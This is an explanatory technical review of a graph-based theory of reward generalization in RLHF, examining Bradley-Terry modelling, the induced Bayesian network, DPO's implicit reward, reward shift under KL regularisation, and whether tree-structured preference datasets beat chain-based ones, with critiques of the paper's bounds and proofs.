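# Reward Generalization in RLHF and the Topology of Preference Data

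## How does the paper describe RLHF, and what does it mean by topology?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any answer, and then tune the language model to write answers that score well. Even a large project collects comparisons for only a small fraction of the answers a language model could give, so most of the scores used in tuning are for answers nobody compared. Reward generalization is the reward model's accuracy on those answers.

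In 2024, Tianyi Qiu, Yaodong Yang and eight colleagues, most of them at Peking University, proposed a graph-based theory of reward generalization. They posted the first version in February as *Rethinking Information Structures in RLHF*, and by the summer they had retitled it to include the word "topological". The final version, *Reward Generalization in RLHF* by Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, was published in July 2025 in the Findings volume of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting.

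### The pipeline and its weak point

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) describes the usual pipeline in three steps. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers to get the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. Next, they sample pairs of responses from the SFT model, ask labellers to choose between them, and fit a reward model to these choices. For the prompt "Please suggest a drink", one response might recommend coffee and the other tea. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model to increase its average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model being adjusted the policy.

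Labellers supply choices and the reward model has to output scores, so fitting it takes an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

P(A beats B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If A's reward is one point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it is three points higher, 95%. Training selects the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Adding ten points to every reward doesn't change any of the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between rewards. The theory therefore uses reward differences between two responses throughout, rather than individual rewards.

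Qiu and colleagues start from a trilemma, which they credit to Stephen Casper and others. Developers want RLHF to cover diverse tasks, need few labels, and produce good behaviour in every situation the model will meet, but they cannot have all three. Qiu and colleagues blame weak reward generalization. If a reward model could infer more from each comparison, the same number of labels would cover more tasks. They assert this diagnosis without testing it, and it can hardly be a complete explanation, since labellers who misjudge answers would mislead even a reward model that generalized perfectly. But it does give developers a reason to consider which comparisons they collect, which they can change cheaply.

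Qiu and colleagues define the information topology of a method as "the layout of the information flow in the algorithmic process". Topology here refers to nodes and the links between them, not to the mathematical field of that name. At the macro level, the nodes are the stages of the pipeline, with information running from people to a dataset, then to a reward model and then to a policy. At the micro level, the nodes are individual responses and the links include the comparisons between them, so two datasets of the same size can have different topologies. The macro-level theory defines what would count as success, but it cannot show that one dataset is better than another, because most variants of RLHF share the same macro-level layout.

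### Encoding preferences, then decoding them

Qiu and colleagues describe RLHF as an autoencoder, a system that compresses its input into a compact code and then rebuilds the input from that code. In RLHF, the input is human preference, the code is the reward model, and the output is the behaviour of the tuned language model, which should match the input.

To make this precise they fix a single prompt and imagine an idealized person whose behaviour agrees perfectly with collective human preferences. Write p_H(y) for the probability that this person gives response y. The person's reward function r_H then follows from a generalized Bradley-Terry formula:

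p_H(y) = exp r_H(y) / Σ exp r_H(y′), with the sum running over all possible responses y′.

Qiu and colleagues model a labeller's comparison of A with B as a number for how much better A seems, drawn at random from a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution centred on r_H(A) − r_H(B). The probability that this number is positive is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability that the labeller prefers A. Real projects mostly record a winner or a coarse grade, which the theory treats as a rounded version of the same number.

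Preferences produce labels through a chain from p_H to r_H to the comparisons. Training reverses the chain, using the comparisons to estimate a reward r_RM and then using r_RM to obtain the policy's distribution p_LM. Encoding p_H as r_H need not lose information, because r_H determines p_H completely. The loss comes from estimating r_H with finitely many noisy comparisons.

The goal is for the policy to match the distribution p_H rather than to maximize reward. Xiao and colleagues give an example in which labellers prefer one response to another by 51% to 49%. A policy that matches p_H gives the preferred response 51% of the time, while one that only maximizes reward gives it every time.

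Using p_H involves two substantial assumptions. The first is that a single distribution can represent everyone. Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two earlier RLHF projects, and the Bradley-Terry model treats all such disagreement as noise around one shared reward. Qiu and colleagues leave the question of how to pool people's preferences to social choice theory. The second assumption is that how often the ideal person would write a response is tied to how strongly labellers prefer it. But a labeller may well prefer an elegant proof that almost nobody would have produced.

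### Theorem 3.1

The main macro-level result gives two conditions under which decoding recovers the input. The estimated reward r_RM is random in the theorem because a different batch of labels would have produced a different reward model.

- As the number of comparisons grows, the largest value of Var[r_RM(y₁) | r_RM(y₂)] over all pairs of responses goes to zero. Given the reward of one response, in other words, the reward of any other becomes certain. The worst pair has to satisfy this, so a good average is not enough.
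- The policy maximizes E[r_RM(y)] + H(p_LM), where H is entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over responses.

Under these conditions r_RM(y₁) − r_RM(y₂) converges to r_H(y₁) − r_H(y₂), and p_LM converges to p_H, uniformly over all responses.

In the first of the proof's two steps, Qiu and colleagues use an independence assumption to turn the conditional variance into the variance of the reward difference. They then apply Chebyshev's inequality, under which the chance that a random quantity lands at least ε from its mean is at most its variance divided by ε². With a variance of 0.01, for instance, the chance of landing at least 0.5 from the mean is at most 4%. As the variance approaches zero, the estimated difference converges to its mean, which they take to be the true difference.

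The second step is about the policy. Maximizing reward plus entropy has an exact solution, known as the Gibbs distribution:

p_LM(y) = exp r_RM(y) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the formula for p_H with the estimated reward in place of the true one. If every estimated reward is within ε of the truth (after removing a common constant), each probability is off by a factor of at most exp(2ε), so rewards that are right to within 0.05 give probabilities that are right to within about a tenth.

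Qiu and colleagues also use a constant β inconsistently in the derivation. Their definition of p_H multiplies the reward by β, while the Gibbs solution in their appendix divides by it. The two agree only at β = 1, the value used in the formulas above. For any other value, the policy converges to p_H raised to the power 1/β² and rescaled, which is either too flat or too sharp. Choosing a suitable entropy weight would fix this, so the error in the statement doesn't undermine the idea.

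### Where practice departs from the theorem

Moving from "settles on its mean" to "settles on the truth" requires a more serious assumption. A reward model might add one point to every response of more than 300 words, whichever comparisons it was trained on. This bonus adds no variance, so the first condition can hold while the policy learns to write needlessly long responses. Qiu and colleagues exclude such cases by treating the reward model as an approximate Bayesian estimate whose errors average out. The theorem therefore covers errors from scarce and noisy data, but not biases that labellers share or that the training procedure introduces.

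The proof also requires a finite set of responses. Limiting their length makes the set finite, but it can still be enormous. Xiao and colleagues note that the small language model OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens (words and pieces of words), which allows around 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens. The first condition covers all of these, even though nearly all are gibberish.

The gibberish turns out to matter for the second condition as well. Practical RLHF does not reward entropy. It penalizes Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the SFT model. With penalty weight β = 1 the best policy is then

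p_LM(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp r(y),

where π_ref is the reference model's distribution. That is p_H reweighted by whatever the reference model already tended to write. Suppose people prefer A to B by 60 to 40, and the reference model writes B four times as often as A. The optimal policy writes B about 73% of the time, even though the reward model is flawless and most people prefer A.

Xiao and colleagues proved that, up to terms that have no effect on the optimum, an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly one is the only regularizer that makes the policy match the preference distribution. The usual KL penalty does not. Their result supports the decoding half of Theorem 3.1, since it singles out the same objective. But when they tried that objective on OPT-1.3B, the output did not read as language. Its perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text, was 2343.56, against about 7 with the KL penalty.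 (On the larger Llama-2-7B the gap was much smaller, 7.15 against 5.48.) They think this is probably because meaningful text is a negligible fraction of all strings and the reward model's scores for the rest are unreliable, so a policy rewarded for entropy drifts into nonsense. They got better results by confining the entropy bonus to responses that resemble natural language. In practice, then, the reference model helps keep the output fluent, which the theorem's objective does not do, and p_H is best read as an ideal that standard RLHF does not exactly target.

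### Do the results carry over to DPO?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Solving the KL formula for the reward gives DPO's implicit reward, r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), which is high when training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference model. Qiu and colleagues argue that DPO implements the closed-form solution of RLHF with a reward model, "and therefore results on RM-based RLHF naturally transfer to DPO".

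This is nearly right as a statement about optima, except that DPO's closed form comes from the KL objective, not the entropy objective of Theorem 3.1. But a theory of generalization concerns finite data, where explicit and implicit rewards behave differently. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds on the same comparisons, using language models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, and measured how often each ranked the preferred answer first. On new examples from the training dataset, the two performed about equally well, with the explicit reward model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. Across five out-of-distribution settings, the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

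A loss of 3% is modest, but *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found an explanation for the gap that is more troubling for the transfer claim. An explicit reward model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the whole response. When it trains on one comparison, the score of a third response rises or falls depending on whether that response's representation is closer to the winner's or the loser's. These representations largely encode meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the winner rises too. For the implicit reward, the change also depends on whether the responses share particular tokens, so a paraphrase in different words can lose reward when the original gains it.

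Razin and colleagues derived this by assuming that the representations stay fixed, then ran experiments without that assumption. In one, they trained explicit and implicit models to prefer replies that agree with a statement over replies that disagree. Both ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to generate good answers as well as recognize them. On a graph puzzle, the implicit models recognized correct solutions 99.3% of the time even though they could not produce one.

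Their tests on ordinary datasets complicate the picture that Lin and colleagues drew. The accuracies below are averages over six language models.

| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
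| | Other mathematics problems | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

A change of wording, rather than a change of subject, hurts the implicit reward most. After training on chat, the implicit reward did better on mathematics and code by ten points. The evidence shows that two reward models can generalize differently even when they learn from identical comparisons with the same loss and starting model, but it is too simple to say that DPO generalizes worse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that DPO's reward, unlike an explicit reward model, is undefined for responses to which the reference model gives zero probability and poorly calibrated for very unlikely ones.

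Razin and colleagues list the work of Qiu's group among analyses that don't account for the type of reward model. The group's theory might be able to accommodate the difference between explicit reward models and DPO. Its micro-level graph, the induced Bayesian network, includes links for similarities that the pretrained model already represents, and one could draw those links differently for DPO. But a result about explicit reward models would then have to be worked out again for DPO.

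### When the policy moves away from the data

Theorem 3.1 applies in the limit of unlimited comparisons, where the reward model is right about every response, so it doesn't matter which ones the policy favours. It matters a great deal with a finite dataset, because labellers compare responses from the SFT model or an earlier policy. Training then pushes the policy toward high-scoring responses, which may look less and less like the ones labellers compared.

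Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, call this reward shift and put a bound on the damage. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1,

error in the policy's average reward ≤ C × (root-mean-square error of the reward model on its training distribution).

The coverage factor C equals √(1 + χ²), where the χ² divergence measures how far the policy's responses have moved from the training distribution. If the policy has not moved, C is 1. Suppose a style of answer that made up 1% of the training responses grows to half of the policy's responses, while relative frequencies within that style, and among all other responses, stay the same. C is then about 5, so a reward model with a typical error of 0.1 on responses from the training distribution could be wrong about the new policy's average reward by as much as 0.5, half the scale.

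This is a theoretical worst case, and a reward model that happens to score the rare style accurately would do much better. Even so, the KL penalty has a second benefit that an entropy bonus lacks, because it keeps C small by keeping the policy near the reference model. Tang and colleagues also conclude that it helps to improve accuracy on the training distribution and to collect comparisons closer to the current policy's outputs.

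The same point affects how to judge a dataset. Qiu and colleagues measure its quality by the average uncertainty that remains about how two randomly chosen responses compare, without giving extra weight to the responses the policy is moving toward. With or without that weighting, quality depends on how much we can infer from a comparison about responses other than the two in it, which their micro-level theory tries to calculate.

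## How can a graph predict what a reward model will generalize?

Qiu and colleagues use their micro-level graph, the induced Bayesian network (IBN), to calculate how a reward model will generalize. Its nodes are all the responses a language model could give to one prompt, whether or not anyone has compared them. Each link carries a probability distribution for one response's reward given the other's. A human judgment about two responses can affect the estimated reward of a third only if links connect them, and the effect weakens as the path gets longer or noisier.

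### Preference edges and inductive bias edges

A preference edge joins two responses, A and B, that a labeller compared. If the labeller rated B better than A by δ, the theory models B's reward as A's reward plus δ, with logistic noise. It assumes this noise has the same spread on every preference edge.

An inductive bias edge joins two responses, such as paraphrases, whose rewards are correlated before the reward model is trained on any human data. The formal definition uses a reward function drawn at random from all those that fine-tuning the pretrained model could produce. The edge exists if the mutual information between the two responses' rewards (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) is above a fixed cutoff. The theory assumes that the two rewards are equal on average, with logistic noise whose spread can differ from edge to edge.

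That last assumption does not follow from the definition. Mutual information is just as high when two rewards move in opposite directions, as they might for "yes" and "no" as answers to the same question. Requiring a positive correlation would fix this. A finding in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, is harder to reconcile with the IBN. Reward models built on the Tulu, Llama and Qwen families each favour text from their own family slightly more than other reward models do, even after the models are separated by training data. So pretraining does affect the scores, as the IBN assumes, but part of the effect is a standing preference for some responses over others, which an edge centred on "no difference" cannot represent.

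### From a path to a distance

Qiu and colleagues illustrate an inference path (a sequence of edges) with opinions about programming languages. Someone prefers "Python is best language ever" to the same claim about Java by 10 points because they like dynamically typed languages. They prefer the Java claim to the C claim by 5 points because they like memory-safe languages. The path from C through Java to Python suggests that they would prefer the Python claim to the C claim by about 15 points, even though they were never asked to compare the two.

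Each step also adds uncertainty. The theory assumes errors on different steps are independent, so their variances add. A standard logistic distribution has a variance of about 3.3, so two steps with this distribution have a total variance of about 6.6, or a standard deviation of about 2.6 points around the estimate of 15.

The inference distance between two responses is the smallest total variance along any path between them. Qiu and colleagues measure a dataset's quality by the mean inference distance over random pairs of responses, where lower is better. They draw the pairs with equal probability from all responses, so gibberish would dominate the mean unless one first limits the set to sensible text.

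In an invented example with four responses, A and B are similar, with a variance of 2 on the edge between them, and so are C and D. A labeller has compared B with C, which adds an edge of variance 3.3. The only path from A to D runs through all three edges, so their inference distance is 2 + 3.3 + 2 = 7.3. Without the human comparison, no path would connect A or B to C or D, so that one label provides information about four pairs (A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D). If a labeller then compares A and D directly, their distance drops to 3.3.

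Alternatively, the project could collect more labels for B and C. Qiu and colleagues prove that with k labels on one pair, the variance of the estimated difference falls to about 3/k. A hundred labels bring the B–C edge down to 0.03, but the distance from A to D stays just above 4, because repeated labels do nothing about the uncertainty over how similar A is to B, or C to D. (Strictly, the definition of a path uses only one of the repeated edges. The proofs combine them as a special case.)

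The 3/k figure also depends on labellers giving a number for how much better one response is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, just picking the better response gives less information. With many choices, the variance is about 4/k if the two responses are equally good and about 21/k if one wins 95% of the time. A single choice gives a finite variance only with a prior assumption about how large reward differences can be.

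### The structural function

Labellers determine the preference edges, but the inductive bias edges depend on the pretrained model and on the domain, such as mathematics or dialogue. Qiu and colleagues summarize the inductive bias edges with the structural function F(M). They divide all responses into M clusters, each holding between half and twice an equal share, and group similar responses so that the largest average inference distance within any cluster is as small as possible. F(M) is that largest average, calculated using only inductive bias edges.

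Two extreme graphs show how F behaves. In a clique, every response links to every other. If each link has a variance of 2, the distance within a cluster is 2 no matter how finely the responses are divided, so F stays constant. In a long chain, each response links only to its two neighbours. If the chain has 1,200 responses and each link has a variance of 0.1, two random responses are on average a third of the chain apart, a distance of about 40. Cutting the chain into 12 segments reduces the average distance within a segment to about 3.3, so F falls as 1/M, where M is the number of segments.

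Qiu and colleagues take fast decay as a sign of a diverse and complex task. In a clique, learning about any one response helps with all the others, whereas in a chain it helps mainly with the neighbours, so labellers have to cover many separate stretches. This is reasonable, but the speed of decay doesn't measure the overall level of F. A clique whose links each had a variance of 50 would also have a constant F, though learning about one response would help very little with the others. In the theory, I = F(1), the average distance before dividing the responses, measures this level separately.

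The analysis covers three cases, in which F falls as a power of M, as a power of log M, or more slowly than either. With an exponent of one half, going from 100 clusters to 10,000 divides F by 10 in the power-law case but by only 1.4 in the logarithmic case. Qiu and colleagues have no measurements that would show which case describes dialogue or mathematics.

F(M) matters because of the shape of a typical path. It starts with a short trip inside one cluster, along inductive bias edges, to a response that somebody compared. It then jumps to another cluster along a preference edge, makes another short trip, and so on. If the comparisons join clusters at random, the number of jumps is roughly

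log M / log(|D|/M),

where |D| is the number of comparisons. With 1,000 clusters and 30,000 comparisons, a typical path has two jumps and three trips. With 300 clusters it needs only 1.2 jumps on average, but the trips are longer because the clusters are bigger. The clusters exist only in the analysis, so one can choose whichever M gives the smallest total. Chain-based and tree-based datasets differ in where the jumps start and land.

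### Should only the best path count?

In the programming example, Qiu and colleagues write that one should combine the evidence from every path between Python and C, but their definition of inference distance uses only the best path. They justify this approximation by saying that the other paths have less influence.

Statisticians studying the Bradley-Terry model have a way to combine paths, which treats each comparison as an electrical resistor. Resistances along a single path add up, just as variances do in the IBN, but a second path between the same two points lowers the total. The combined figure is called the effective resistance. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that when every linked pair has many comparisons, the error in the estimated qualities grows with the square root of the graph's resistance, and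 that no method can do much better. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, have since bounded the error for each pair of items in almost any well-connected graph. For n items, the error in the estimated difference between items i and j is at most of the order of

√(R_ij log n) + (log n)² / λ₂.

R_ij is the effective resistance between items i and j. The spectral gap λ₂ measures how well connected the whole graph is, and is small when the graph has a bottleneck.

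Once a labeller has compared A with D in the four-response graph, two paths connect those responses, with variances of 7.3 and 3.3. Combining the paths gives a variance of 1 / (1/7.3 + 1/3.3), or about 2.3, while the best-path rule gives 3.3. The combined figure is exact for Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise and close for logistic noise. The choice of rule can change which label is worth paying for. Suppose the project has one comparison of B with C and can afford one more. The figures below are mean distances over the six pairs.

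| Next label | Best path only | All paths combined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| B with C again | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| A with D | 3.5 | 2.2 |

The project should get a second opinion on B and C under the best-path rule, but it should compare A with D if all the evidence counts.

The two rules differ more in denser graphs. Han and colleagues show that if labellers compare each pair at most once and the graph is well connected, the effective resistance between two items is close to 1/d_i + 1/d_j, where d_i and d_j are the number of comparisons involving each item. For two items with 20 comparisons each, this is about a tenth of the variance of one comparison. If nobody compared the two directly, the best path between them has at least two steps, so its variance is at least twice that of one comparison, or about 20 times the effective resistance. A single response rarely appears in 20 comparisons,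 but the IBN proofs treat clusters of responses as nodes, and a cluster can easily appear in that many.

Leaving out evidence can only overstate the uncertainty, so the IBN's results are still upper bounds. But a dataset with a smaller upper bound isn't necessarily better. Combining evidence too freely is also risky, because many inductive bias edges might come from one feature, such as length, and treating them as independent would count the same evidence many times.

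### Does a reward model behave like the graph?

The IBN describes what one could infer from a dataset. To apply this to real reward models, Qiu and colleagues assume that a trained reward model approximates an ideal inference machine on the graph. They argue that each comparison is a soft constraint, and that training keeps changing the model as long as the model violates any constraint. A converged model therefore satisfies the constraints jointly, which they take to be equivalent to inference along paths of several steps.

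This argument explains why a reward model fits the pairs in its training data. It explains much less about how the model scores other responses, because many different reward functions fit the same pairs, and the details of training determine which one the model learns. In the paraphrase experiment by Razin and colleagues, DPO's implicit reward failed where an ideal inference machine with links based on meaning would have succeeded. The explicit reward models passed, which is encouraging, but a paraphrase is only one step from the training data, and the theory requires the model to handle longer paths too.

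The restriction to a single prompt may be a bigger problem. Qiu and colleagues say that the approach extends "seamlessly" to varied prompts, but labellers compare answers to the same prompt, so preference edges never run from one prompt to another. If a project collects one pair per prompt, each prompt's graph has a single preference edge, and most of what the reward model learns must come from similarities between prompts, which the IBN as defined leaves out. Links between prompts would have to relate reward differences rather than individual rewards, because under the Bradley-Terry model the rewards for two prompts can differ by any constant.

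Qiu and colleagues also never built an IBN for a real model. They suggest that experiments could determine its structure, but call this "outside the scope of the present study". One could try fine-tuning the same pretrained model into many different reward models and recording which responses' scores rise and fall together. Without something like this, the theory can show what would follow if F had a certain shape, but cannot predict how a particular reward model will generalize.

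### Earlier results for a fixed set of items

The link between the comparison graph and the accuracy of the scores was known well before the IBN. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) studied a fixed set of d items, each with an unknown quality score, and a budget of n comparisons chosen in advance. They bounded the smallest total squared error of the scores achievable in the worst case, using the Laplacian, a matrix that records how often each pair is compared. This error is at most proportional to d / (λ₂n), where λ₂ is the spectral gap of the Laplacian scaled by the number of comparisons.

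The best graphs achieve an error proportional to d²/n. They include the complete graph, where every pair is compared, and the star, where every item is compared only with one central item. In a barbell, every pair within each of two groups is compared, but only one pair links the groups, so everything about how the groups relate depends on that pair. Its error is at least proportional to d³/n, as is that of a path or a cycle. With 100 items and the same number of labels, this error is larger than that of the best graphs by a factor on the order of 100.

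These results don't apply directly to language models. Even on the best graphs, the number of comparisons has to grow with the number of items, and the score of an item nobody compared can't be determined. The IBN's main addition is inductive bias edges, which avoid this problem by connecting responses that appear in no comparison.

Qiu and colleagues prove only upper bounds for the IBN. Shah and colleagues proved both upper and lower bounds, so they can conclude that a barbell is worse than a star, which upper bounds alone can't show. Their bounds still leave a wide gap for a path, where the upper bound is proportional to d⁴/n and the lower bound to d³/n. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) attributes such problems to the reliance on spectral gaps and credits work on effective resistance with finding the right quantity.

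Both approaches depend heavily on the Bradley-Terry model or a similar one. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens without it. Suppose the better of two items wins 75% of the time, however small its advantage. A star design, which compares every item with a central one, is among the best designs under Bradley-Terry. Here it shows which items are better than the central one, but not how those items rank against each other, even with unlimited labels. An inference path has the same weakness, since adding 10 and 5 to get 15 only makes sense if preferences depend on differences between scores.

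### Connectivity that can be measured

A more recent theory also covers responses that nobody compared, and its central quantity can be calculated for real datasets. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the set of reward functions that a model could learn. They define the connectivity of a dataset as the smallest value, over all pairs of functions f and g in this set, of

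(mean squared disagreement between f and g on the compared pairs) / (variance of f − g on the test responses).

If connectivity is low, two reward functions can give almost the same results on the training comparisons but different results on the test responses, so we cannot determine from the data which is right. The choice of functions serves the same purpose here as the inductive bias edges, because it limits how independently the scores of two responses can vary. When each item has its own free score, connectivity reduces to the spectral gap that Shah and colleagues used.

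The mean squared error in predicted reward differences is then at most proportional to 1/connectivity times a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. For common kinds of model, this term shrinks like 1/√n for n comparisons, so a dataset with half the connectivity needs about four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Accuracy also depends on the margin, the true difference in reward between two responses. An error of one point will not reverse a ranking if the responses are five points apart.

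In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues varied how good the losing responses tended to be. Connectivity fell when those responses were nearly always bad or nearly always good, and low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy. High connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, which is expected of a worst-case measure.

They then took 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets and trained a linear reward model on each sample, using fixed internal representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four models on the same UltraFeedback questions, with a separate reward model supplying the correct answers.

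| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF have larger margins than SHP but lower accuracy, and their low connectivity to the test questions is a plausible reason. Pukdee and colleagues point out that both datasets concentrate on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. But accuracy does not closely follow connectivity. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly higher accuracy. UltraFeedback has the highest accuracy despite having less connectivity than SHP. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its larger margins, but it also had the advantage of matching the test set. The four datasets differ in subject, style and source of labels, so comparing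 them cannot isolate the effect of connectivity.

The experiment supports the general idea behind the IBN, that the choice of comparisons affects accuracy on responses outside the dataset. It doesn't test the IBN itself, because it involves no graph of similar responses and no inference distances, and the mean inference distance can disagree with the dataset's connectivity. Suppose no comparison touches a cluster containing 1% of responses, and an inductive bias edge with a variance of 50 links that cluster to the rest. Only about 2% of random pairs have one response inside the cluster and one outside, so the weak link adds only about 1 to the mean inference distance. But the dataset's connectivity is zero if the reward model is flexible enough to shift that cluster's scores without changing the others.

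## Why should tree-structured comparisons help, and does the proof show it?

Qiu and colleagues use the induced Bayesian network to compare two kinds of preference dataset. In the usual kind, which they call chain-based, the language model writes every response independently. In a tree-based dataset, it writes an opening, continues it in several ways, then does the same with each continuation. Many of the finished responses, the leaves of the tree, therefore share their opening text. Labellers compare pairs of leaves.

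According to the paper's abstract, tree-structured comparisons reduce reward uncertainty by up to a factor of Θ(log n / log log n), where n is the number of comparisons. The idea is worth testing, but the proof supports only a much weaker claim.

### How the theory models each dataset

The chain-based model is simple. Each comparison is an independent draw of two responses from the set of all possible responses.

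The tree-based model (Assumption B.19) has B subtrees with B leaves each. To build it, one picks B starting points at random from all responses, then picks B leaves at random from the responses within an inference distance of F(B^(1+γ)) of each starting point, where F is the structural function and γ is a positive constant. If the subtrees together covered all the responses, the distance inside each would be about F(B). The extra γ makes the subtrees tighter, so together they cover only a fraction B^(−γ) of the responses, which is a tenth for 100 subtrees and γ = 0.5. The dataset consists of n random pairs of leaves from the whole tree.

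Only one pair in B has both leaves in the same subtree, and the model treats leaves from different subtrees as entirely dissimilar. This theory doesn't use the intuitive explanation, which may well be true, that trees help because labellers see two answers that differ in a single place, revealing exactly what they like or dislike.

### Where the saving comes from

In a chain-based dataset, each jump on an inference path lands on an arbitrary member of a cluster and the next jump leaves from another arbitrary member, so the path has to make a trip across the cluster every time. Taking the variance of one label as the unit, Proposition B.17 bounds the total by a constant times

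(number of jumps) × (1 + F(M)),

where M is the number of clusters.

In a tree-based dataset, every jump starts and ends at a leaf, and the leaves of one subtree are close together. Long trips occur only at the two ends of the path, because the responses we want to score are probably not in the tree and may be some way from the nearest subtree. Proposition B.20 gives

F(B / log B) + (number of jumps) × (1 + F(B^(1+γ))).

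Suppose a path has four jumps, each adding a label variance of 3.3, while each long trip adds 50 and each short trip inside a subtree adds 2. The chain-based path has five long trips, for a total of about 263. The tree-based path has two long trips and five short ones, for a total of about 123. The difference grows with the number of jumps.

The log B in the first term comes from choosing starting points at random. Dividing the responses into B equal clusters would leave more than a third of the clusters without a starting point. With B / log B clusters, each gets about log B starting points and hardly any have none, but the clusters are larger and the end trips longer.

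### The bounds

Theorem 4.5 uses the number of clusters or subtrees that minimizes each expression. The bounds for the two kinds of dataset differ only when F follows a power law, F(M) ~ I·M^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. Here I is the average distance between responses before any human comparisons.

| | Chain-based | Tree-based |
|---|---|---|
| Case A (uncertainty inside clusters stays large) | I (log n)^(1+α) / (n^α log log n) | I (log n)^(2α) / n^α |
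| Case B (uncertainty inside clusters shrinks toward zero) | I^(2/(2+α)) n^(−α/(2+α)) | the chain's bound × (log n)^(2α/(2+α)) |

In case A, both datasets do best with about n / log n clusters or subtrees, which is roughly as many as n random comparisons can connect. A path then has about log n / log log n jumps. The chain-based bound multiplies this number by the cost of a long trip. The tree-based bound avoids the multiplication but has longer end trips, which leaves it lower by a factor of

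(log n)^(1−α) / log log n.

The figure in the abstract is the limit of this factor as α approaches zero.

In case B, labels are so plentiful that many comparisons link each pair of clusters. One jump is enough, so there are no middle trips for the tree to reduce. The tree still has longer end trips, and the chain's bound is lower by a factor of (log n)^(2α/(2+α)).

If F falls only as a power of log M, or more slowly, the two datasets have the same bound. Large clusters are then nearly as good as small ones, so one can use few enough clusters to keep paths short.

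The table below uses n = 20,000, about the size of each dataset in the paper's experiments, with natural logarithms and all constants ignored.

| α | Case A: chain's bound divided by tree's | Case B: tree's bound divided by chain's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 4.2 |

At α = 0.9, the tree does worse than the chain even in case A. It would eventually overtake the chain, but only once n had more than a quadrillion digits.

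Qiu and colleagues conclude that trees are best for highly diverse tasks with limited data. Within the power-law case, their formulas imply the opposite about diversity. They treat faster decay of F as a sign of a more diverse task, but the tree's advantage shrinks as α rises. Their example of an extremely decentralized task is a long line of responses, where α = 1. The appendix gives the same formulas for every positive α, and at α = 1 the tree's bound is the higher one in both cases.

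### Comparing upper bounds

A more basic problem is that every entry is only an upper bound, so a smaller entry doesn't prove that a dataset is better. The abstract uses Θ, which normally means that a quantity grows at exactly the stated rate. Proving that would also require lower bounds, and Theorem 4.5 has none.

Shah and colleagues faced the same situation with a hypercube, one of the comparison graphs they analysed for a fixed set of items. Their upper bound on its error exceeded the best possible error by a factor of log d, where d is the number of items, and they said they did not know whether the hypercube was optimal. The gap between trees and chains is smaller than a factor of log n, so the same caution applies.

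The bounds are probably loose by about this much. At n = 20,000 and α = 0.1, the case A formula for chains gives 2.0·I, using about 2,000 clusters. But Proposition B.17 allows a range of cluster counts, and 141 clusters need only a single jump, which lowers the bound to 0.61·I. The theorem's formula for chains gives a tighter bound only beyond about 10^27 comparisons. The tree's formula gives 0.59·I, so its lead falls from a factor of 3.4 to about 4%. Evaluating Proposition B.20 directly, with the largest tree that 20,000 comparisons allow, gives at least 0.61·I, which eliminates the remaining lead.

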